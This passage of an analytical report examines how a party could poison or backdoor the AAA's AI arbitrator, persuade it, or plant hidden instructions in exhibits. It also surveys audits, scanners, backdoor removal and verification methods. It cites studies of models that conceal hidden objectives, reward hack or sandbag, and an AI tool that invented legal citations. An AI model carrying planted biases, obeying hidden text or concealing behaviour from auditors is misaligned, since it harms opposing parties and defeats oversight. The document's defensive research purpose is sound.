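Orsby could try to bias the base model by posting comments on web pages. By the earlier estimates, it would have to try to post on at least 8 million pages, and the resulting preference might not last through OpenAI's post-training. An OpenAI employee or data contractor would have much better access, but a steel supplier would have to find one willing to risk their career over an $80,000 dispute.

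If the AAA moved to a newer base model, a bias that an insider had planted in the old one would probably disappear. But web comments that were still online could end up in the new model's training data too.

### Past awards and expert labels

The American Arbitration Association's own training material is a smaller target. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, helped build the system. The announcement doesn't specify whether "trained" means that engineers changed the model's weights or used the awards to write and test its instructions. If they only wrote instructions, a reviewer could at least read them and look for bias.

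The collection of awards is private, so unless Orsby broke in or bribed someone, it could add to the collection only by arbitrating real cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn a simple backdoor. If each arbitration cost Orsby $40,000 in fees, 50 awards would cost $2 million, and Orsby would still have to win the cases. The awards also might not teach the model to favour Orsby by name, since the AAA may have removed names to protect confidentiality.

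Choosing which cases to arbitrate would be cheaper. A supplier that settles its weak cases and arbitrates only its strong ones leaves a record in which suppliers usually win, even if every award is correct. Firms already have ordinary reasons to do this, so the 1,500 awards could favor one side without anyone intending to bias the model. Best Lawyers, a legal directory, asks which cases the AAA used and who won them, and those are the right questions to start with.

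The expert labels are easier to influence because fewer people write them. Construction attorneys and arbitrators from the AAA's panel gave feedback at every stage of testing. An attorney who mostly represents suppliers might honestly think that a port closure excuses a late delivery, and pass that view on to the model. A dishonest attorney could give the same feedback to bias the model deliberately, and it would be hard to tell the two apart.

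It isn't clear how much one expert could bias the arbitrator. In Tong and colleagues' experiments on poisoned judges, an annotator could raise scores but not make a judge prefer one side in a comparison, even by poisoning 10% of the examples. Experts who work under their own names also have more to lose than anonymous data contractors.

### Rehearsing a case

Each party writes part of the case file, so Orsby needs no special access to influence the judge through its filings. It can also practise with the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding simulated decision. The AAA's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* stresses that the simulator is a separate product, meant for planning and settlement, but the law firm Dechert describes it as using the same AI reasoning as the arbitrator.

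Orsby could write ten versions of its statement, test them all in the simulator and file the one that wins most often. It would have to guess what Tellwick will file, although it could infer a good deal from letters exchanged before the dispute. Lawyers already rehearse in front of colleagues, but a colleague's reaction is only a rough guide to an arbitrator's. If the simulator and the arbitrator run on the same model, Orsby can find the biases that model already has by trial and error, without having planted any.

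Tellwick can rehearse its case too, and it could run the dispute with the two firms' names swapped to see whether the decision changes. The AAA could look for users who submit dozens of slightly different versions of one case.

### Text that wins without an argument

An AI judge can approve text that makes no argument. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied models that check whether an answer matches a known solution, and found that trivial text containing no answer could get them to mark the response correct. The team then trained a judge on examples of such empty responses labelled as wrong, which nearly eliminated the problem for the kinds of text they tested.

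A construction dispute offers more protection than that test did. The judge also has Tellwick's filing, and a human arbitrator would notice a filing with nothing in it. Orsby would more likely add such text to a real argument, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would help.

Instructions hidden in an exhibit are a more serious risk, because a person may not see text that the model reads. Tellwick can check the AAA's summaries and might notice an error that the hidden text caused there, such as a wrong description of the delivery records. The summaries would not show the effect of hidden text that changed only the analysis or the draft award.

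### How far better arguments move AI judges

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the quality of the arguments affects who wins. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so a competent judge could have ruled either way.

Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each. Twenty judges, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then ruled on cases in which two different advocates argued opposite sides. Suttle and Lillis assigned the sides at random, so an advocate would win about half the time if only the merits mattered. For each pair of advocates, they measured a judge's persuadability as

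p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins, and n is the number of cases between them. The better advocate's win rate is 0.5 + p, so p = 0.25 means it won 75% of the time.

All 20 judges could be persuaded. The better advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge, averaged over all pairs of advocates. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, the better advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time. In a follow-up test with those two advocates, the team reversed the order of the parties and their arguments.

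| Judge | Better advocate's wins, all pairs | Better advocate's wins, most unequal pair | Rulings that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.0% | 67.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.8% | 72.4% | 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.3% | 73.3% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 68.5% | 89.7% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58.9% | 63.1% | 57.8% |

The first three rows show results for the higher of two reasoning settings. The order test used Gemini 3.1 Pro because Google had withdrawn the earlier version. Each figure for the most unequal pair is based on about 100 rulings, so small differences between judges mean little.

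GPT-5 nano had the lowest persuadability score, but more than half of its rulings depended on the order of the arguments. It probably couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one. When the team gave it only an argument against its initial ruling, it changed that ruling 82% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.1 and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An operator that chose a judge for its low persuadability score could therefore end up with the worst one.

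Suttle and Lillis conclude that order has a substantial effect on all the judges, but this is doubtful for Gemini. With no arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two runs of an identical case could then disagree up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), more than the 11.2% in the table. The same calculation gives at most 6% for Claude, so order does seem to matter for Claude.

Claude changed its ruling in 55% of trials, instead of 11%, when the prompt also contained its own first decision followed by a user's objection. In the AAA's process, the parties never see a draft, so they can't argue with it. This secrecy stops Tellwick from finding a bias, but it also stops Orsby from talking the model out of an unfavourable ruling.

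### Good arguments or good wording?

A judge should respond to a good legal point, so some of this persuadability is desirable. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having advocate models compete against copies of themselves that had not seen the arguments from the real case. The informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, but its win rate was usually below 61%. Legal content seems to account for part of the advantage, though the experiment can't show how much.

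Two law graduates also chose the more persuasive argument in each of 180 pairs. They agreed on only 100 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. But neither shared the AI judges' lowest rating for GPT-4o, so the AI judges may have been reacting to something the graduates didn't value.

The more successful style also varied by judge. The side that made more separate points won 55% to 59% of the time before the four Qwen judges, but only 43% to 45% before Gemini 3 Pro. A party that knows which model will draft the award can therefore adapt its writing style to that model.

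The study did not include human judges, who may be just as easy to sway. It also gave both sides the same agreed facts, whereas Tellwick and Orsby disagree about what happened at the port. Strong shipping records might matter more than good writing in their dispute.

### Persuasion compared with poisoning

Persuasion looks like a much better investment for Orsby than poisoning. With GPT-5.1 as judge, the better advocate in the most unequal pair won about 72% of its cases, 22 points above an even split. The planted preference that remained in Graf and colleagues' largest model was 2.3 points. The two measures are different, but if both carried over to rulings, 22 points would give Orsby about eleven extra wins in fifty, worth nearly $900,000, for the price of a chatbot subscription.

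But Tellwick can buy the same subscription, which removes most of Orsby's advantage. A planted bias would remain no matter how well Tellwick argues. As more firms use equally good models to write their filings, persuasion should decide fewer cases, and a small planted bias could decide more.

Orsby's arguments are in the file, where Tellwick can answer them and a human arbitrator can read them, but poisoning leaves nothing there to answer. Once planted, the poison also works without further effort, while Orsby has to win the argument again in each case.

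For a single dispute, Orsby would do best to spend its money on the filing. Poisoning starts to make sense only for a firm that expects many disputes against opponents who argue as well as it does.

### The award that a Quebec court annulled

Courts have begun to consider how much of a decision an arbitrator may leave to AI. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award because of the arbitrator's delegation to AI. An earlier US challenge, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, had raised the same question. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the Quebec decision the first publicly reported annulment because of AI-generated reasoning.

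The case, *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, concerned a claim of C$1,225,000 for housing provided between 2019 and 2021. The contract required notice of a dispute within 90 days, but notice came three years after the dispute arose, according to Blakes' *When AI Hallucinates the Law*. In August 2025, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. An AI tool had made up all the legal citations in the award.

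The court had no record of how the arbitrator had used the tool. According to the Commercial Litigation Blog, it inferred from the invented authorities that he had either relied on the tool without adequate checking or not fully engaged in the reasoning himself. Because those authorities were the award's legal basis, the court treated this as delegating the decision. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, Law360 reported in *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

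The ruling does not ban AI. The law firm Fasken says that using it lightly, or on secondary issues, is no reason to annul an award. According to Daily Jus' *No Delegation of Judgment* (2026), the decision applies only to awards in which AI produced the legal reasoning and the arbitrator did not effectively verify it. An arbitrator may therefore use an AI draft, but has to check the reasoning and make the decision personally.

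In the AAA's process, AI always writes the first draft of the reasoning, so an award would depend on the second half of that test. Unlike the parties in Quebec, the parties have agreed to the process, and a Quebec ruling does not bind American courts. The law firm KJK considers the enforceability of these awards largely untested (*AAA ICDR® Introduces an AI Arbitrator*, 2026).

Even if other courts adopt the Quebec test, it may do little against a planted bias. The Quebec arbitrator was caught because he cited cases that did not exist. A biased draft for Orsby could cite real cases and quote the contract accurately, but give the port closure too much weight. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when there are no hallucinations. One sign would be a final award that matches the draft word for word, but Tellwick never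 receives the draft.

### What the human arbitrator would catch

The AAA makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes, and trains its arbitrators to review AI analyses. An arbitrator who knows construction would probably reject a draft that ignored a clause or misread a delivery date. The arbitrator also edits the list of issues before the AI analyses them, which should make it harder to approve a draft without thinking about the case.

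A close case is different because a ruling for either firm would be defensible. Suppose that an arbitrator working alone would choose Orsby half the time. With a draft on the desk, the arbitrator adopts its winner in a share d of cases and otherwise decides independently. If the draft favours Orsby with probability q, Orsby's chance of winning is

d × q + (1 − d) × 0.5

With the optimistic backdoor estimate from earlier, q is about 75%. If arbitrators adopt the draft's winner in 80% of close cases without forming their own view, Orsby wins 70% of the time. Over fifty cases worth $80,000 each, that is ten extra wins, or $800,000. If arbitrators adopt the draft's winner in only 20% of close cases, Orsby gains two or three wins. The value of a planted bias falls in proportion to how often arbitrators form their own view.

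The Quebec award shows that an arbitrator can sign a decision without even checking its citations, but we can't tell from one case how common this is. KJK also warns that arbitrators may rely too heavily on the AI's analysis. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't.

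The survey's title implies that experience creates trust, but people who already trust AI may use it more. People who trust a tool may also still check its rulings. But if experience does increase trust, the arbitrators who review the most drafts may be the least inclined to question them. They also have a practical reason to start from the draft, since reading the whole file and forming their own view first would use up much of the time the system is meant to save.

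The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether the arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. This information would help Tellwick, but an overall rate would be hard to interpret. If arbitrators overturned only 2% of drafts, the drafts might be very good or the arbitrators might be approving almost anything.

The AAA could test how much a draft sways arbitrators by giving them old, closely balanced cases, some with a draft favoring the buyer, some with a draft favoring the supplier and some with no draft. If arbitrators usually ruled for the side their draft favored, human review would offer little protection in cases like Tellwick's.

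## Audits that searched for planted behaviour

Both the human arbitrator and the losing party could miss a planted bias that changes only close rulings, so someone has to look for it in the model itself. Researchers have tested such audits by planting behaviour in models and checking whether auditors can find it.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and trained the model not to reveal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to identify it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

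Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. Three successes out of four are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also had something to find, whereas someone auditing a real AI judge doesn't know whether anyone has planted anything and has to decide when to stop looking.

Auditors did worse in another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. Auditors who could only send inputs and read outputs could not identify those models.

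### AuditBench

People can't repeat an audit once they know what was planted, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another, very close to what Orsby wants, was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally.

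The team made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Half learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents that described it as a known fact about the model. The team then trained every model not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses. The team counted a run as a success if any of the ten was right. The auditor could always use ordinary chat, and in most runs it had one extra tool.

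| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, many prompts at once | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's side of the conversation, many at once | 53.2% |
| Auditor supplies the first words of the answer, many at once | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
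| Pushing the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked because a second model wrote a wide variety of prompts for them. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, it often didn't. In two thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool, the auditor never used it. The honesty tool made the audits worse because the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor then investigated them.

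Having the model write the user's side of the conversation was especially good at exposing the favouritism towards Anthropic staff. The auditor rarely found this behaviour through chat, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. But when the model wrote as the user, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models. Someone auditing an AI judge could likewise ask it to write the parties' filings and check whether one supplier's name appears repeatedly.

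The auditor's success depended as much on how the model had learned the behaviour as on the tools. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training. On the latter models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

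This is bad news for a firm that worries about its contractors, because a contractor who writes sample rulings is demonstrating a behaviour, and demonstrated behaviours are harder to find than described ones. Planted web pages more often describe a behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that plain statements planted a backdoor much better than sample conversations did, so an outsider's most effective method may also be the easier one to detect. This may not hold for planted web pages, however, because the documents in AuditBench came at the end of training, not in the middle of a web-scale dataset.

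These success rates are a poor guide to a real audit. Much stronger auditing models are now available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to make better use of the tools. But allowing the auditor ten guesses is generous, and they think behaviour planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than behaviour that develops in other ways. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a clean model, which an arbitration service would need to know before it withdrew a judge.

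### Microsoft's scanner

An auditor who suspects a backdoor can also search for the trigger directly. The scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026 does this for open-weight models, without knowing either the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. It relies on three signs that Microsoft found in backdoored models:

- When the trigger is in the input, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the text. Its output also becomes much less random, because one response is now far more likely than any other.
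- The model tends to have memorised the examples that planted the backdoor. Given only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, it may reproduce parts of those examples, including the trigger.
- Incomplete or corrupted versions of the trigger often work too, so a search doesn't have to find the exact wording.

The scanner first gets the model to produce a large amount of the memorised text, then picks out pieces that might be triggers and inserts each into ordinary prompts. It ranks the pieces by how strongly they produce the three signs. This only requires running the model, not training it. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

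According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In a sample that small, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

How reassuring is a clean scan? If π is the auditor's estimate beforehand that the model has a backdoor, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is

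π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

With π at 10%, d at 88% and f at zero, the chance falls to 1.3%. But if the scanner always misses the kind of backdoor used, d is zero and the chance stays at 10%.

### What the scanner doesn't cover

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. On models trained to write insecure code, where the response varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six cases. An award for Orsby would vary even more, because it has to discuss the facts of each dispute, and only the verdict would be predictable.

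The scanner may also miss a trigger that depends on context, or one that the attacker has trained to work only in its exact form. Souly and colleagues found that ordinary clean training can also make a trigger this exact, which would weaken the third sign.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a backdoor triggered by a topic, obsessive talk about Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have triggered the backdoor. A backdoor that responds to "a late delivery by Orsby" is also closer to a topic than to a fixed phrase.

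An untriggered bias has no trigger for the scanner to find.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for recovering triggers from the weights of small fine-tuned models. The first version recovered 8 of 12 triggers when three attackers had pushed the evidence into deeper layers of the model, and an improved version recovered all 12. In many of these tests, however, the trigger appeared in one of every eight training prompts, and a trigger that common would be hard to overlook in a set of sample rulings.

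If the original model is available, an auditor can compare it with the fine-tuned copy. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) did this for two backdoors. One made the model repeat a hostile phrase, and the other made it insert a remark about whales into an otherwise normal answer. The comparison detected only the traces that fine-tuning had left on ordinary text, and an attacker can remove those through training.

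A backdoor may be easier to catch while it is operating. In the models from *Sleeper Agents*, a simple detector could predict misbehaviour from the model's internal state. Given one triggered input and one ordinary input, it scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time, without any information about the trigger. An operator could run such a detector on every case. Nobody has shown that it would detect a slanted ruling, which differs much less from normal behaviour than a hostile phrase does, and an attacker who knew about the detector could train the model to evade it.

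### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

A firm may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it first. In November 2026, SecurityLab reported on three new ways to disable hidden triggers. In some tests, they cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to 10% or less.

In one method, the developer adds a separate block to the model during fine-tuning, steers any planted behaviour into it, and switches the block off before using the model. This could help an arbitration service that fine-tunes a judge on a contractor's examples, but not a firm that buys a judge already trained.

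Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, describe a method that does work on a finished model. They make six copies of the suspect model and plant a different backdoor in each. They also train a matching copy on the same clean data but without the backdoor, and subtract one set of weights from the other:

Δᵢ = θᵢ(poisoned) − θᵢ(clean)

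Both copies contain any backdoor that was already in the suspect model, so it largely cancels out in the comparison. The remaining difference shows which parts of the model change when it learns a backdoor. Li and Kim reset the parts that changed most strongly and consistently, on the theory that the unknown backdoor uses them too. They then fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

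The table shows attack success rates for two Llama 2 models, averaged over five ways of planting the backdoor. All the averages are recalculated from the paper's individual results, because two of its printed averages don't match them.

| Model and planted behaviour | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, slanted tone | 28.2% | 29.2% | 2.1% |
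| 13 billion, slanted tone | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| 7 billion, refusing to answer | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
| 13 billion, refusing to answer | 87.7% | 87.8% | 26.5% |

Of the two planted behaviours, the slanted tone is closer to favouring a party, and the method nearly eliminated it. Fine-tuning on the same 200 examples without the reset had no effect. But the refusal backdoor still worked about a quarter of the time in the larger model, and commercial judges are larger still. The method also reduced quality somewhat. In one test, the smaller model scored 17.6% on school mathematics after the treatment, compared with 23.0% for a clean model.

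Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a simpler approach. The defender plants a harmless backdoor of their own and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears as well. The team ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, with backdoors that made an agent delete files or transfer money. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of them. (The paper lists only 44 experiments in which some of the original backdoor remained, so the true share may be slightly higher.)

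Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then removed nearly all of the original backdoor's remaining effect. In 35 of 40 runs, the original worked less than 5% of the time afterwards. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also found, in experiments with Llama models, that removing one backdoor can suppress others.

The original behaviour never survived the first step intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. A defender who suspected a backdoor triggered by a company's name could therefore plant another triggered by the name of an invented company. But an attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. When a model had two to four, the first step erased only 36% of them.

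In all these experiments, the researchers knew the original trigger, so they could check whether it still worked. A real defender can't do this. An arbitration service that treated its judge with either method would have good reason to think most backdoors were gone, but it couldn't confirm that any backdoor planted in its own judge was among them.

### Suppressed or erased?

Huang and colleagues also examined the internal state of one treated model. The model behaved normally when given the trigger, but its internal state still showed signs that it had detected the trigger.

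In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested how easily such remnants can restore a backdoor. They used several methods that edit the weights of LoRA adapters, including the remaining method in SecurityLab's report, which Li and Kim published in October 2026. These methods stopped the backdoor at first. But after Fu and Gao trained the repaired models for a single pass on five poisoned examples, most of the backdoors worked between 91.7% and 100% of the time.

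A clean model learned the same backdoor from the same five examples in two passes. An attacker who can get five examples into the training data can therefore do about as well by starting again, so the remnants save very little effort. They would matter more if ordinary training could revive a backdoor by accident, as happened with some of the Llama models in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, but Fu and Gao didn't test that. Their own improved method kept the backdoor from returning at all after one pass and limited its return to about 43% after two.

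Attempts to switch a backdoor off while the model is running have been less successful. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models by pushing the models' internal states in a chosen direction. A direction based on general questions about misbehaviour did no better than a random one. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. The removal method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also assumes that someone has already identified the trigger.

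### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tools won't find every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no test can find in a practical amount of time, under standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

A trigger can work roughly like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the person with the secret key can produce. The trainer could then produce the trigger at any time, while an auditor could try inputs for years without finding it.

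The proof shows that such backdoors are possible, not that anyone has put one in an AI judge. Researchers are still working on the idea, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Kalavasis and colleagues about planting undetectable backdoors in language models.

This concerns trainers much more than outsiders, because a trainer can design the backdoor and build it into the weights. Someone who only posts text relies on the developer's normal training to create the backdoor and can't control how the model stores it. The model has to learn the trigger from examples, so it may memorise them and respond to similar triggers. It is very unlikely to learn a secret signature check from a few hundred web pages.

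An auditor has at least a chance of finding the bias if Orsby introduces it by posting comments, but if Orsby bribes an engineer at the company that trains the judge, passing every available test might not be evidence that the judge is unbiased.

### What each kind of access allows

An auditor's chances of finding a planted bias depend on what the developer provides and on the kind of bias. The table is a judgement based on the experiments so far, none of which involved a judge that favoured a party in close disputes.

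| Auditor has | Untriggered bias | Backdoor with a fixed response | Backdoor that slants close rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Can find it with enough test cases | Can find it if a test happens to include the trigger | Needs the trigger and many close cases |
| Weights as well | Little extra help so far | Good chance, unless the trainer hid it well | Unknown |
| Training data as well | Can retrain without suspect data and compare | Can also search the data for the trigger | Can retrain, but still needs the trigger to see a difference |

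The best tools in AuditBench read only the model's outputs, but they also needed control over its exact input text, so that it would continue a raw passage or write the user's side of a conversation. Many commercial services accept only ordinary chat messages. An auditor limited to those would be closer to the 35.5% success rate than to the 58.0%.

Access to the weights gave auditors limited help in AuditBench. Tools that read or changed the model's internal state raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger concealment training. Weights are much more useful when the auditor searches for something specific, as Microsoft's scanner does. An auditor with the weights can also try to remove the planted behaviour, which is impossible through a chat window.

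Neither AuditBench nor the scanner gave the auditor the training data, although both showed that a model can reveal some of it. With the data, an auditor could look up every document that mentions Orsby and find out who wrote it. But reading the documents alone would miss poison that looks harmless, such as honest rulings that a contractor has selected to favour one side.

When a contractor supplies some of the training examples, the auditor can train a second judge without them and compare the two judges on the same cases. Graf and colleagues detected their 2.3-point bias in much the same way. The second training run would cost about $40 in computing for a small judge like those in *BadJudge*, so an arbitration service could afford one for every contractor it uses. To test for text planted in pretraining, the auditor would have to repeat the pretraining, which would cost about as much as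 making the original model.

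## What an audit of an AI judge would have to show

An auditor can find out whether a contractor biased a judge by retraining it without that contractor's examples. Before Tellwick trusts a ruling on the late steel, it also needs to know that the model the auditor tested is the one that will rule, that the model treats both sides evenly in ordinary cases, and that nothing in this case file will trigger a backdoor.

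Most of the checks involve running the judge many times. The cost estimates below assume 20 cents per ruling, a guess for a short case file.

### Where the data and weights came from

An audit should start by establishing where the model and its training data came from. The auditor needs the hash of the base model, a copy of every later training set, and a list of who wrote each example and who else they worked for. An arbitration service can supply these records cheaply for its own fine-tuning if it keeps them from the start. Only the developer can document the pretraining data, mostly by listing web addresses.

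Someone also has to check that the listed data produced the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a system, AFTUNE, for customers whose provider fine-tunes a private model for them. The provider divides the computation into blocks and records each one's inputs and outputs. The customer then recomputes selected blocks inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. If the provider had secretly changed the weights during one of those blocks, the recomputed outputs wouldn't match the recorded ones.

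The chance that such a check catches a change depends on the share of blocks the customer recomputes. A customer who recomputes 50 randomly chosen blocks out of 1,000 has a 5% chance of catching a change made in only one block.

Even a full recomputation shows only that the provider trained on the agreed data. If Orsby's contractor had slanted 300 of the sample cases, AFTUNE would confirm that the provider had trained the judge on them but would not detect the slant.

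### Proof that the audited model is the one that rules

The operator could switch to a different model after the audit, and the parties would see only a plausible award. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting such a switch from the model's replies alone. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of a compressed copy were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. When asked to identify themselves, models gave at most their family and maker. A provider can also recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the audited model, so test cases for a judge would have to look like ordinary filings.

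A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026) from TokenRhythm Technologies, does better if the auditor has the claimed model's weights. The auditor calculates how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for harmless differences in settings, and counts the replies that still look odd. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in service charges. When another model answered 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time.

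In one setting, however, it never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. The substitute was the previous release of the same model. A copy of the judge fine-tuned slightly to favour Orsby might be even harder to tell from the original.

Sampling also works poorly against an operator who switches models only for Orsby's cases. If those make up one request in 1,000, a sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including at least one.

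The parties therefore need evidence about their own ruling. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that could provide this evidence. The provider publishes a commitment, a file that ties the provider to one set of weights. It then attaches a cryptographic proof to each reply, which anyone can check to confirm that those weights produced the reply.

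*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that checking a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Producing the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as an ordinary reply. That is far too expensive for a chatbot, but in a dispute over $80,000, it would only raise the cost of a ruling from 20 cents to between $14 and $19. FlashProve is still a prototype, tested on a model with 400 billion parameters, and its makers don't promise that the running code matches the protocol they proved secure.

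Rerunning the ruling takes fewer resources. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which the same model, input and settings always give exactly the same output, so anyone who can run the model can check a disputed ruling. On ordinary systems, tiny rounding differences can change the text between runs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing each token with what a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. This adds no overhead for the provider.

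The seed matters because an operator can cheat even with a model that nobody has tampered with. In an evenly balanced case, an operator who tried ten seeds would have a 99.9% chance of getting at least one ruling for Orsby, and could issue that one. Comparing the model's internal states would not catch this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that such a comparison shows only that a text is consistent with the model, not that the model's own sampling produced it. The seed should come from a public source, such as a lottery draw, after both sides have filed. If Orsby knew the seed earlier, it could test drafts of its filing and see the exact ruling each would get.

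The parties have to agree on more than the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) lists other things a register of models must fix, including the version of the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the rule for choosing each token and the version of the software. The entry for an AI judge would also need to include the judge's instructions.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way to link test results to the specific model that was tested. The auditor and the provider load the model, the test code and the test cases into trusted execution environments, run the tests there, and publish signed results in a public register. Users can then check that they are dealing with the audited model without the provider having to hand over its weights, though everyone has to trust the maker of the chip.

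None of this makes the judge fair, because a poisoned model can prove its identity as easily as a clean one.

### Testing for untriggered bias

In a swap test, the auditor gives the judge the same case twice, with the parties' names exchanged. For example, a firm called Orsby is the supplier in one version and the buyer in the other. A judge that ignores the names will rule for the same side of the contract both times, so Orsby wins once and loses once. If the judge rules for the other side after the swap, the same firm wins both times.

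Some of these changes are just inconsistency on close calls, which should help each firm about equally often. The measure of bias is therefore the net difference, δ: the share of pairs in which Orsby wins both versions minus the share in which Tellwick does. If ψ is the share of pairs in which the ruling changes at all, the number of pairs needed is about

n ≈ (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

The two constants reflect the usual standards, under which a fair judge fails the test 5% of the time and a judge with a bias of size δ fails it 80% of the time.

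| Net bias (δ) | Points added to Orsby's chance of winning | Pairs needed if 10% change | Pairs needed if 50% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 | 76 | 390 |
| 4.6 points | 2.3 | 370 | 1,850 |
| 3.3 points | 1.65 | 720 | 3,600 |
| 1 point | 0.5 | 7,800 | 39,000 |

The net bias is twice the gain in Orsby's chance of winning because the planted preference affects both versions. The 2.3 points left in Graf and colleagues' largest model would therefore appear as 4.6 points, if they carried over to rulings at all. The last column applies when every case is evenly balanced and the judge picks its verdict at random, since half the rulings would then change by chance.

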